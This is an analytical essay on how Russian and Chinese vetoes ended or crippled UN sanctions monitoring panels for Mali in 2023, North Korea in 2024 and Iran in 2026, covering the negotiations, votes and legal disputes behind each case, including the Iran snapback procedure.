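By then Mali had stopped dealing with the panel. The authorities revoked the experts' visas in June 2022. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Mali* (Sollazzo, Arka and colleagues, 2023) records that they also answered none of the panel's letters, including its requests to visit. The four experts worked from outside the country. They visited 17 other countries, including Russia, and relied on interviews, company documents and information from other UN bodies.

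The panel's gravest findings concerned a recurring pattern of sexual violence in the Mopti region since 2022, committed by Malian soldiers, their "foreign security partners" and local militias. It estimated that this alliance was involved in more than 50 cases of violence against women in 2022. In September 2022, foreign fighters went from door to door in the village of Nia-Ouro, looking for men and money. The panel learned of at least five alleged cases of sexual violence by the foreign fighters there and two by militiamen, and put the number of victims at between 12 and 21, including two girls.

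The panel believed that the foreign fighters were using such violence to spread terror and deter anyone from threatening them. In one passage it wrote that the acts "may indicate" a systematic practice, but in another it said it believed they were systematic and planned. Besides the conduct of the government's side, the report described alleged rapes by fighters from armed groups linked to the peace agreement, killings by Islamic State, and the money that armed groups made from gold and smuggling.

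The panel also found that one of the eight men on the sanctions list, Mohamed Ben Ahmed Mahri, had a Malian bank account under a shorter version of his name. The list lacked that version, so the bank had not frozen the account. Mahri had told the panel he had sold his shares in a company called Tilemsi Holding, but the panel found documents showing that he still owned a quarter of it. One client, unaware of his stake, had paid the company about $172,000. Mahri had also flown abroad despite the travel ban. The airline added the names of everyone under the Mali sanctions to its check-in system after the panel contacted it.

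### Nineteen days of negotiation

France and the United Arab Emirates, which were jointly responsible for drafting the renewal, circulated their first draft on 11 August. According to Security Council Report's *Mali*, they kept it short to reduce tension with the Malian government. Council members negotiated on 16 August, the same day Mali asked the Council to let the sanctions lapse.

The request is in *Letter dated 16 August 2023 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (Coulibaly 2023). Mali's foreign minister, Abdoulaye Diop, wrote that his government had wanted sanctions in 2017 because the Coordination and the Platform were fighting each other, and that they had since stopped. He accused the panel of exceeding its mandate and writing "hostile, biased reports", whereas Mali, he said, had always been willing to cooperate. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the panel's unanswered letters.

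In his argument, Diop also left out the government's part in the fighting. Albania's representative told the Council that hostilities between the government and the armed groups that had signed the agreement were now breaking the ceasefire. The Council's three African members, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, wanted to keep the sanctions to safeguard the agreement because clashes had resumed.

The penholders added four paragraphs, drawn largely from the African members' proposals. They left out wording on human rights and sexual violence that several members wanted, and a proposed paragraph on the panel's need for access to Mali. China and Russia still broke silence on 25 August by objecting to the draft. The American ambassador later said that much the same text had passed the silence procedure, which does not fit this account. The United Arab Emirates then suggested changing the length of the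 mandate and the number of experts, and Russia proposed revising the mandate of the sanctions regime, but neither approach produced a deal.

On the night of 29 August the penholders put their final text in blue. It now acknowledged Mali's request and emphasised that the Council was ready to review the sanctions at any time. Russia responded with its own draft, which was similar except that it would have dissolved the panel immediately.

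The penholders' draft, the UN Security Council's *France and United Arab Emirates* (2023), would have extended the panel's mandate to 30 September 2024. Security Council Report gives the new end date as 30 September 2023, but its *August 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) noted that the existing mandate already ran to that date. The draft also asked the panel for a final report by 15 August 2024, about two weeks before the sanctions would have come up for renewal again.

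### The votes of 30 August

When the Council met, Russia and China asked for more consultations, and the African members were willing to allow them. The American ambassador, Robert Wood, who was presiding, at first insisted on voting. Russia demanded a procedural vote on the question. Wood suspended the meeting, then let members consult. They came back without an agreement and voted on both drafts.

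| Draft | Sanctions | Panel | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and the Emirates | To 31 August 2024 | To 30 September 2024 | 13 | 1 (Russia, a veto) | 1 (China) |
| Russia | One final year | Dissolved at once | 1 (Russia) | 1 (Japan) | 13 |

The United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council's Failure to Renew* gives the length of Russia's proposed extension as one year, as does Security Council Report, but Wood spoke of six months.

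China abstained even on the Russian draft, although it supported the content, because its instructions had not arrived in time. France complained that Russia had put the text to a vote without discussion. Before the vote, Nebenzia warned that if members rejected the draft, there would be "no coming back" to the subject. Members had good reason to take this seriously, because Russia had issued a similar warning over Syria in July and kept to it.

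Had eight of the 13 abstaining members voted for the Russian draft, the sanctions would have continued for another year. Wood argued that the sanctions would be ineffective without the panel, and the case of Mahri's bank account partly supports him. But rejecting the draft released Mahri from the sanctions altogether. Members may have thought that accepting the draft would encourage Russia to remove monitors from other sanctions regimes, or they may have hoped for a better text, since several offered to keep negotiating.

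Splitting the renewal into two resolutions would probably not have saved the panel. Russia would presumably have let the sanctions pass and vetoed the panel, which would have produced the outcome its own draft proposed.

The sanctions expired the next day. The panel's mandate had another month to run, but the experts had no sanctions left to monitor. The United Nations' *Non-renewal of Measures Imposed by Security Council Resolution 2374 (2017) concerning Mali* (2023) announced on 22 September that the Secretariat had removed the list of eight names from its website.

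### Russia's reasons and its rival draft

Nebenzia defended the veto by arguing that the Council had set up the sanctions at Mali's request, and that it was pointless to impose a kind of guardianship on the country against its government's wishes. Doing so, he said, would also damage Mali's cooperation with the UN while the peacekeepers were leaving. Russia added that keeping a panel the government opposed would hurt the peace process the sanctions were meant to support.

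Wood said instead that Russia wanted to stifle "uncomfortable truths" about Wagner. Russia's deputy ambassador, Polyanskiy, told Reuters that this was speculation and resembled "paranoia", according to a report carried by the American broadcaster VOA.

Russia's rival draft gives each side some support. Russia could have ended the panel with its veto alone, but it offered to extend sanctions whose usefulness it had doubted in 2017, and Nebenzia presented this as a concession to the African members. The draft would still have removed the panel, which Mali had accused of bias. It looks like a compromise between Mali's government, which wanted the sanctions gone, and neighbours that wanted them kept.

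But Mali had asked for the sanctions to end, and Russia's draft would have extended them. If the government's consent had decided the matter, Russia should have let the whole sanctions regime lapse. Keeping the sanctions also posed little risk to Russia. They applied to only eight northern Malians. Because the committee decided by consensus, Russia could have blocked the listing of any Wagner commander, but it had less control over what the experts wrote.

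The draft is therefore good evidence that Russia objected mainly to the panel, but it does not prove why. Russia may have wanted both to help an ally and to avoid further reports about its contractors, and both aims required the same vote. Mali's lack of consent cannot fully explain Russia's position, because Russia was willing to continue the sanctions without that consent.

### Can a panel work without the host's consent?

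Russia's practical objection deserves an answer even if its motives were mixed. The experts could not visit the places they wrote about, which limited what they could establish. For example, they calculated that armed groups earned between $36 million and $41.5 million a year from guarding gold mines in northern Mali, but acknowledged that they needed access to the mining areas to be more precise. They had also relied on help from the peacekeeping force, which was now leaving. The penholders' draft offered no remedy beyond a general call on all states to facilitate the panel's work. If the panel had continued for another year, its reports might well have been less detailed.

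Still, the panel had investigated Mahri's finances and gathered accounts of the attack on Nia-Ouro without entering Mali. Unlike a peacekeeping force, a small group of investigators can do much of its work from elsewhere. Mali could obstruct the panel but had no vote in the Council, so it needed a permanent member to close the panel.

The weight that the host's objection deserves also depends on the monitors' task. A panel meant to help the parties carry out a peace agreement can achieve little if one of them refuses to speak to it. But a government will often reject a panel that reports violations by its soldiers, and closing the panel for that reason would let the accused end the investigation. The Mali panel did some of both kinds of work. The Council could have left contact with the parties to the Algerian-led mediators and kept the panel for investigation, although nothing suggests that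 Russia would have accepted this.

### Who still watches Mali

Wood overstated the case when he told the Council that once the peacekeepers had left, the panel would be the only UN mechanism still monitoring and reporting on human rights abuses in Mali. *Russian Veto Puts Rights in Mali at Risk*, published by Human Rights Watch, pointed to the UN Human Rights Office and a UN independent expert on Mali, as well as the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. But these bodies also needed Mali's cooperation for much of their work, and in February 2023 Mali had expelled the head of the peacekeeping force's human rights section.

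Public reporting on abuses has continued. On 25 April 2026 an al-Qaeda-linked group and Tuareg fighters seeking to overthrow the military government began coordinated attacks across the country. Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026), published that June, found that all sides had unlawfully attacked civilians. In October Human Rights Watch reported new atrocities in central Mali by the army and the Africa Corps, the Russian-controlled force that succeeded Wagner. The organisation's researchers had analysed and geolocated video showing the aftermath of an apparent Malian drone strike on the village of Guélédié on 16 September.

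If Russia hoped to keep its fighters' conduct out of public view, the veto failed. The bigger loss was the panel's official standing. Governments had generally answered its letters, the airline had changed its procedures after the panel contacted it, and its reports went to a committee that could impose sanctions if no member objected. Human rights investigators can document a massacre, but they have no UN mandate to trace a listed person's money, and since September 2023 there has been no Mali sanctions list to enforce.

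The veto probably did not cause the return of large-scale war. The committee had added nobody to the sanctions list since 2019, and the peace agreement was already deadlocked when the panel wrote its last report.

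## North Korea 2024, where the monitors ended but the sanctions stayed

The Mali sanctions and their panel came up for renewal together, so one veto ended both. The sanctions on North Korea, by contrast, have no end date. The Council imposed them in resolution 1718 of 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and then tightened them repeatedly. By 2017 it had adopted ten resolutions on them, all unanimously, according to *After Russia's Veto* (2024), an analysis from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea. The Council created the panel of experts separately, in resolution 1874 of 2009, after a second nuclear test, and had to renew its mandate every year. It did so 14 times with no votes against.

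Any permanent member could end the panel by blocking its renewal each spring, but none could lift the sanctions alone. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, which ended the monitoring but left every prohibition in force, including the ban on North Korean arms exports and the cap on petroleum imports.

### How the panel worked

The Secretary-General appointed the panel's eight experts. They analysed what governments told them about breaches, recommended better enforcement, and identified people and companies for the sanctions list (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). They also wrote to governments, companies and individuals for information.

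The panel wrote a midterm report and a final report each year, and sent both to the sanctions committee before the Council. Under the draft that Russia vetoed, the next final report was due on 14 February 2025 according to the UN (2024), but on 21 March according to Security Council Report. The earlier date was presumably for the committee and the later one for the Council, which would have given committee members about five weeks with the text before it came out.

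Reports tended to leak during those weeks. The press was covering the 2023 final report in early February, soon after the committee was due to receive it. A year later, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Associated Press had obtained the summary of the next final report about four weeks before publication. China wanted the 2023 renewal to require the committee, the panel and the UN Secretariat to prevent such leaks.

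The experts also disagreed among themselves. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2023) describes difficult working relationships and a dispute over whether the panel could write separate reports on individual missile launches. Russia apparently cited the bad relations when it proposed that the Secretariat get the committee's consent before appointing experts. Since the committee decides by consensus, Russia could then have blocked any candidate. The United States, which drafted the resolution, left out both this proposal and China's wording on leaks. China and Russia objected during the silence procedure, but accepted a new paragraph recalling the Council's standing exemption for humanitarian aid. The Council unanimously renewed the panel's mandate on 23 March 2023, 13 days after the first draft.

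### The last report

The panel's last final report, S/2024/215, came out on 7 March 2024. It ran to 615 pages, according to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), and much of the detail was in its annexes.

The panel was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, which had brought in about $3 billion over six years. It was also looking into 17 thefts from 2023, worth perhaps $750 million. Some governments apparently believed that such thefts supplied half of North Korea's foreign income. The panel also judged that the country had probably exceeded its annual cap on oil imports for the sixth year running, by a factor of two or three. North Korean tankers had made 87 deliveries to the country's ports by the end of September 2023. Fifty-five states called for action on the oil imports, but China and Russia blocked it.

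The pages most awkward for Russia concerned the Angara, a merchant ship that governments had told the panel was a known ammunition carrier. On 12 September 2023 the ship delivered 300 containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to a Russian naval facility. Other evidence suggested the cargo was explosive and that trains took it to a military depot not far from the front in Ukraine. The panel had no direct proof of what was in the containers, and it described the arms transfers as still under investigation.

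### Five drafts in a month

The United States started earlier in 2024, circulating its first draft on 26 February. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2024) describes the talks that followed. Members met on 1 March and received a second draft on 5 March. They met again on 7 March, the day the panel's report came out, and 14 March. The United States put a third draft under silence procedure on 15 March and then a fourth, but China and Russia objected to both. It put the fifth directly into blue for a vote on 22 March.

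The United States postponed that vote shortly before it was due, to allow more talks. A diplomat had told Reuters that a veto was a "strong possibility", according to The Business Standard's *Strong possibility Russia will veto resolution on North Korea sanctions*. No new text emerged over the next six days, and the Council voted on the fifth draft on 28 March.

| Request | Made by | Fifth draft |
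|---|---|---|
| All the sanctions expire each year unless renewed | Russia | Refused, but the Council would be ready to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025 |
| No midterm report | China | Report kept but made confidential, with an oral briefing for all UN members |
| Committee must endorse the panel's reports before the Council gets them | China | Refused |
| Committee reports to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90 | China | Accepted |
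| Clear authority for the panel to report on single incidents | South Korea | Weakened to a request to keep the committee "informed" of breaches |

The concessions were substantial. Keeping the midterm report confidential would have left the public with one panel report a year instead of two. China's proposal on endorsement would have gone much further, because it would have let any of the committee's 15 members stop a report from reaching the Council.

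Annual expiry of the sanctions was harder to compromise on. If members disagreed after the promised review, the sanctions would continue, whereas under Russia's proposal they would lapse. Accepting that proposal would have kept the panel for another year but let China and Russia end both the panel and the sanctions in 2025. Even a government that valued the panel highly could reasonably refuse those terms.

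The United States might have offered an expiry date for only some of the sanctions, such as those that harm civilians most, which China and Russia had long wanted to ease. But the majority would still have made a concession in return for a panel whose renewal Russia could veto the following spring.

### The vote and the reasons given for it

Russia forced a procedural vote on the agenda at the start of the meeting and lost. Thirteen members then voted for the draft, Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

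Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, argued that the sanctions had not achieved their aims, had not encouraged dialogue and were a heavy burden on North Koreans. He called for an open review of them. He also said the panel had become a weapon for the West and was producing biased work from newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. China's ambassador agreed that sanctions should not be indefinite, but did not vote against the panel. According to Radio Free Asia (2024), the Russian foreign ministry's spokesperson, Maria Zakharova, said the next day that the veto was in line with Russia's interests.

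The American representative replied that Russia had cast the veto because the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations in the past year. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera "to avoid being caught red-handed". Malta's representative said that most members would have preferred a technical rollover but had accepted the concessions as a compromise, and that the Council should discuss the sanctions separately from the panel.

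The General Assembly debated the veto on 11 April. Fifty-five delegations spoke, according to *The 68th and 69th plenary meeting of the General Assembly* (Office of the President of the General Assembly, 2024). Many defended the panel's independence, while others thought its investigations lacked impartiality. Some pointed out that many governments relied on the panel because they cannot check for themselves who is evading the sanctions. Several wanted the Assembly to find a way to keep the panel's functions going after 30 April.

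### Russia's offer of another year

At the same debate, Russia announced its own draft, which it circulated the next day. The draft would have extended the panel for one year and declared it imperative for the Council to decide on "updating the parameters" of the sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).

On that description, Russia was asking for less than it had in March, because the sanctions would have continued if members failed to agree on changes. But the draft went well beyond the review the United States had offered. It would have committed the Council in advance to the view that the sanctions needed changing, which China and Russia could then have cited in later negotiations. In return, the panel's supporters would have got a one-year extension, after which Russia could have vetoed renewal again.

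The United States, which could have vetoed the draft, apparently didn't expect it to pass. On 17 April its UN ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told reporters in South Korea that she did not expect Russia to cooperate in any effort to monitor the sanctions, and that her government was looking for alternatives inside and outside the UN. Russia seems to have paused the talks on 30 April, the day the panel's mandate expired.

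Russia's position had hardened by June. Nebenzia said in an interview with a Russian state news agency that Russia would not let the Council restore the panel or create anything similar (Sputnik, *Russia Will Not Allow Restoration of Mechanism for Reprimanding North Korea*, 2024). Two days after the agency published the interview, Russia and North Korea signed a treaty that reportedly commits each to give military aid if the other is invaded.

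### Was Russia hiding its own breaches?

The timing supports the accusation. Russia had voted to renew the panel in 2022 and 2023, when the sanctions were just as open-ended and North Korea was already testing missiles in defiance of them. By March 2024 Russia was also buying arms from North Korea, and the panel had begun to write about the purchases. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the shipments at more than 10,000 containers of munitions and equipment, possibly including more than three million rounds of ammunition.

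In April, the panel's last month, three of its experts travelled to Ukraine to study the debris of a missile that had landed in Kharkiv in January. They told the committee that the debris came from a North Korean Hwasong-11 series missile and that Russian nationals appeared to have procured it, which would breach the arms embargo. Reuters reported the finding on 29 April, one day before the panel closed. The finding came too late to have caused the veto, but Russia could have expected similar findings if the panel had continued for another year.

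Concealment doesn't fully explain the veto, though, because the evidence on the Angara was public before the vote and closing the panel could not stop other governments from publishing more. In April 2025 Russia and North Korea both confirmed North Korea's military support, as Australia's ambassador to the UN noted in a letter to the Council on behalf of several governments (Larsen, 2025). CSIS suggests that Russia was also returning a favor to a supplier it needed for the war. The veto would have served both purposes, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each one mattered.

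Russia also had a better argument about the sanctions than its critics admitted. North Korea had kept building nuclear weapons and missiles despite them. 38 North's article on the panel's last report treats it as certain that Russia ended the panel because of what it had seen, but also concludes that the report showed the sanctions had reached a "failure point". China and Russia had backed a draft to ease the sanctions in October 2021, before the arms trade began. Because the sanctions never expired, the panel's renewal was the only regular vote that gave Russia any leverage over them.

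Russia had helped cause the sanctions failure it complained of by blocking action on the oil cap, and the White House said Russian petroleum shipments in March 2024 also appeared to break the cap. The sanctions had not failed completely, since the panel thought North Korea probably still depended on foreign suppliers for some of the materials in solid-fuel missiles. Nebenzia was also wrong to claim that only North Korea faced open-ended sanctions with no provision for altering them. The sanctions on Libya have no end date, and China's ambassador told the same meeting that the North Korea resolutions contain a "reversal clause" for adjusting the measures.

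The veto also did nothing for the North Koreans whose hardship Russia cited, because it left the sanctions unchanged. Russia could have pressed for changes by accepting the promised review and, if nothing came of it, vetoing the panel in spring 2025. Waiting would have had little downside for Russia except another year of the panel's reports. This alternative weakens the defense that Russia was carrying out a threat after the majority had refused its terms.

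That makes the reports the more likely reason for the veto, though not a certain one. Russia may have expected the review to change nothing. Its April draft would also have let the panel work for another year, which a government determined to stop the reports would not want. But Russia could make that offer safely if it expected the other members to refuse.

The panel was also accused of bias. It relied heavily on what governments chose to tell it, and those most willing to help were often opponents of Russia or North Korea, which was a good reason to check its evidence carefully. On the arms trade, however, three of the panel's experts went to Ukraine and examined the missile debris themselves.

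### The committee without its panel

The sanctions committee still exists and has kept most of its formal powers. It advises governments on how to apply the sanctions, collects their reports on what they have done, and considers requests to let aid into North Korea. The 1718 Committee's *Chair's statement* (2024), which Swiss ambassador Pascale Baeriswyl delivered eight days before the veto, reported 99 humanitarian exemptions since 2018. The committee aims to decide urgent requests within two working days. This work does not require investigators, although the panel used to help governments with their reports. Even while the panel existed, many governments had not submitted all the reports they owed.

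The committee lost its own means of finding out who was violating the sanctions. After the veto, Baeriswyl asked governments to supply what information they could. Several former experts also sent the committee an unfinished report in mid-May 2024. According to Security Council Report's *August 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024), it contained evidence that North Korea had laundered $147.5 million through a virtual currency platform that March. The committee now depends on outside material, such as the reports of a monitoring team that 11 states set up in October 2024. In a letter, Larsen encouraged the committee to consider the team's first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. But the committee acts by consensus, so Russia can block any response to evidence about its own conduct.

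The committee still reports to the Council every 90 days, because the proposed change to 120 days failed with the rest of the draft. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that the committee still had no chair for the year, because Council members could not agree on how to share out such posts. The Council's president for the month was expected to present the report instead. China, which had abstained on the panel's renewal, held the presidency in May.

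A critic quoted by 38 North shortly after the veto predicted that the sanctions would persist in a "zombie-like state", with nobody updating or monitoring them. The Council had already stopped updating them, having last adopted new sanctions on North Korea in December 2017. The outside team does monitor them, but some Council members appear to feel that it lacks the authority of a body mandated by the Council.

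### Did compliance get worse?

North Korea's breaches have continued, and some have grown. The country sent more troops to Russia in early 2025. The American government says that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency that year (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported "very serious" advances in the weapons programme, probably including a new uranium enrichment plant. He put the arsenal at a few dozen warheads. The same month, the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Council that North Korea's new five-year military plan violated several of its resolutions (UN Geneva, 2026).

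It is much harder to show that the end of the panel caused any of this. While the panel was still monitoring it, North Korea exceeded the oil cap six years in a row and shipped munitions to Russia in 2023. Russia's need for arms is enough to explain the growth in military cooperation. The theft figures are much higher than the $750 million that the panel was investigating for 2023, but they come from different investigators, and one or two large thefts can change a year's total. The panel had also been the UN's main source of such figures, so its closure removed the most natural basis for comparison.

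Any effect is more likely to appear among banks, shipping companies and small governments, which might act on a name or vessel number in the panel's reports. North Korea and Russia were not going to obey the sanctions because of criticism. According to a 38 North article, though, the panel's revelations had caused friction even for committed violators. Researchers could test whether the veto weakened compliance by comparing how many governments reported to the committee, and how often banks and ports acted on information about North Korean evasion, before and after April 2024. Without such figures, the claim is plausible but unproven.

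## Iran from 2015 to 2026, where a veto could restore sanctions and another ended their monitoring

In 2024 Russia could end the panel on North Korea but not the sanctions, because the sanctions had no end date. In 2015 the Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran but kept a procedure, known as snapback, that could restore them even if Russia or China objected. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used snapback in 2025, and the UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions returned on 27 September that year. Russia and China deny this. In September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the panel that was supposed to monitor the sanctions, which had had no members for a full year.

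Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. They required Iran to stop enriching uranium, which can be used in power stations or, if enriched further, in bombs. On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to accept limits and inspections in exchange for the lifting of sanctions. Six days later the Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

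### A vote on keeping the sanctions lifted

If Iran had broken the deal, its critics would normally have needed a new resolution to restore the sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. Paragraphs 11 to 13 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) put the opposite question to the vote:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The state doesn't need a seat on the Council.
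2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft that would keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member submits such a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council adopts the draft, sanctions relief continues.
4. If it does not, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The complaining state can halt the process by telling the Council that the problem has been solved. The Council can also stop it, but that takes nine votes and no veto.

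A complaint therefore gives sanctions relief an expiry date, and any permanent member can block an extension. Even if 14 members think Iran has kept its promises and vote to continue the relief, the sanctions return if the United States votes no. Russia used the same kind of vote to end the panels on Mali and North Korea, but in Iran's case the veto would enforce an agreement. Russia or China could not protect Iran with a veto, because vetoing the resolution to continue relief would bring the sanctions back.

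The sanctions return if the Council has not adopted the draft by the deadline, whether or not it votes, so a Council president friendly to Iran could not preserve the sanctions relief by refusing to schedule a vote. The restored sanctions have no end date, so the United States, for example, could keep them in force with a reverse veto in Caron's sense.

Resolution 2231 also used a default to protect trade. Governments that wanted to sell Iran certain nuclear goods applied through a joint commission of the parties. The commission's recommendation counted as approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days, so no permanent member could veto a sale the commission had recommended.

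Snapback is easy to abuse, though, because it depends on what the complaining state "believes". One Western permanent member could complain, veto the draft and bring back sanctions even if every other member thought Iran was complying. Iran had not yet begun to reduce its compliance when the United States left the deal in May 2018, and Washington could have used snapback instead. The resolution protected contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions returned, if the business was consistent with the deal. The Council also promised to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board, but neither could stop the process.

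Unless the old sanctions had already returned, the procedure would expire with the rest of resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and the Council would close the Iranian nuclear file.

### The votes of September 2025

The United States had already tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant, but other Council members widely dismissed the attempt because the country had withdrawn, according to Security Council Report. The sanctions stayed lifted. Although snapback was designed to run automatically, it depended on whether governments accepted the notice that started it.

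By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent purity. The deal had allowed 3.67 per cent, and weapons need about 90. In June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency.

The three European governments sent their notice on 28 August. They wrote that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. By acting in August, they ensured that the 30 days would end before Russia took over the Council presidency in October.

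South Korea, which held the presidency that month, submitted the required draft on 8 September but delayed the vote while talks continued. The next day, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on arrangements for resuming cooperation. But the agreement set no deadlines, and the Europeans could not have checked before the 30 days ended whether Iran was carrying it out.

In the Council's vote on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continuing sanctions relief, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. South Korea abstained on its own draft, which it had submitted only because it was Council president.

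The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so the three Western permanent members' votes against it were not vetoes. Security Council Report had expected the United States to veto the draft if it got nine. Snapback still made a difference, because it reimposed the sanctions without a resolution that Russia and China could veto. Nine members voted against relief, which suggests that an ordinary resolution to reimpose the sanctions might also have found nine votes, but Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed it.

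A week later, on 26 September, Russia and China tried to gain time with a draft that would have extended resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* shows that every member voted as it had the week before. Russia argued that Iran was making serious progress on the Europeans' conditions, citing the Cairo agreement. France replied that Iran still had not revealed the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Slovenia said an extension should come with precise conditions.

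The deadline passed at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of 27 September. It was still evening in New York, so some governments date the return of the sanctions to 27 September and others to 28 September.

### Whether the sanctions really returned

Russia's ambassador had told the Council after the second vote that there had been no snapback and would be none. Russia gave a fuller legal argument at a March 2026 meeting, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain because they had broken the deal themselves, by not delivering the economic benefits Iran was supposed to receive and by keeping up their own sanctions after October 2023. It relied on the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a party that breaks an agreement cannot use the remedies in it.

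Russia also argued that the deal required the parties to take a complaint through a dispute procedure in Vienna before bringing it to the Council, and that the Europeans had never done so properly. On this view, their notice was void and the vote of 19 September had no legal effect. Resolution 2231 therefore expired on 18 October 2025 with the sanctions still lifted, and the Council no longer had any Iranian nuclear file to discuss. China and Iran reach the same conclusion. China adds that the Council never agreed that the Europeans were entitled to use snapback.

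The British ambassador answered that the resolution requires only that a participant give notice of what it believes to be significant non-performance. The Europeans also say they used the dispute procedure in January 2020. They argue that the old sanctions did not end on the expiry date of 18 October, because paragraph 9 cancels that termination if snapback has already happened. The UN Secretariat has acted on this view and restored the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees it. Russia calls these steps illegal and accuses the Secretariat of breaching the Charter's rule that UN staff may not take instructions from governments.

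The wording of resolution 2231 supports the Europeans on most of these points. Paragraph 11 calls for a notice from a participating state, and Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. It does not make a state's right to complain depend on its own record. China's objection is the weakest, because if snapback had needed the Council's agreement, Russia or China could have blocked it and the procedure would have been pointless.

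Russia's best argument is about the dispute procedure. The resolution only "encourages" the parties to settle problems through it, but it also endorses the deal, which sets out steps to take before a complaint goes to the Council. Security Council Report describes snapback as a two-stage process for this reason. The Europeans started the first stage in 2020 but suspended it, and sent their notice to the Council more than five years later. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough, and resolution 2231 doesn't give anyone the job of deciding whether a notice is valid.

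Governments have therefore acted on their own views of whether the sanctions are in force. France says that states from many regions have begun asking the committee for exemptions, which they would not need to do if they thought the sanctions had lapsed. Russia and China do not consider themselves bound by the sanctions. The United States accuses Russia of breaching the restored arms restrictions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in early 2026, but on Russia's reading those restrictions were not in force.

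### A committee without a chair

The 1737 committee, named after the 2006 resolution that set it up, oversees the sanctions on Iran. It has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* pointed out, so Russia and China could not end it by vetoing a renewal. But all 15 members have to agree on its chair and its reports. Russia and China refused to accept a chair for a committee that, in their view, did not exist, and this became part of a wider deadlock over committee chairs. The country presiding over the Council each month filled in as chair.

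In March 2026 the United States drafted a report covering almost six months. According to Security Council Report, the draft apparently stated that the committee had held no meetings but had received nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and had not objected to any of them. Each time, Russia and China had written to repeat that they did not recognise the committee. They then objected to the report, which stopped it from going to the Council.

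Russia and China had little reason to stop exemptions, which loosen the sanctions, but by approving a report they would have accepted that the committee was working.

They also blocked the Council's programme of work for March because it included a meeting on the committee. The United States called the meeting for 12 March anyway, less than two weeks after it and Israel began bombing Iran. Russia argued that the agenda item, "Non-proliferation", had ceased to exist on 18 October and demanded a vote on whether to meet. The veto does not apply to votes on the agenda, so Russia and China lost by 11 votes to 2.

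The majority had won only the right to hold a debate. It had no report to discuss, and it could not appoint a chair or experts by the same kind of vote. The American ambassador claimed that by formally objecting to the report, Russia and China had shown that the committee "exists and is functional". That argument is weak, because a state can object to a report on the grounds that the issuing body has no authority, and both countries had said so in writing.

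On 9 June, Russia and China again blocked a report, Russia again demanded a vote on the agenda, and the Council again voted 11 to 2 to meet. Liberia, an elected member, proposed that the Council ask the Secretary-General for temporary reporting by UN staff, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Council would then not have needed to agree on a chair or appoint experts. But Russia or China could presumably have vetoed a resolution making the request, and Russia already regarded the Secretariat's work on the sanctions as unlawful. At that meeting, Russia also promised to keep resisting any attempt to revive the panel of experts, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026).

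### The panel that never had a member

The panel's mandate came back with the sanctions, under resolution 1929 of 2010, but only for a year. The Secretariat invited applications, and by March 2026 it was selecting candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed members, but they were never approved (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Council members have to agree on the appointments by consensus (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Russia and China could therefore keep the panel empty without casting a veto.

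On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council. The Council met the next day, with 16 days left in the panel's mandate. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that Britain called for a chair and the experts to be appointed, and that Bahrain, which Iran had attacked with missiles and drones, urged members to agree on the experts quickly.

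The United States proposed renewing the Iran sanctions panel's mandate until September 2027. On 17 September, 11 members voted in favour, Russia and China vetoed the proposal, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The mandate was to expire on 26 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

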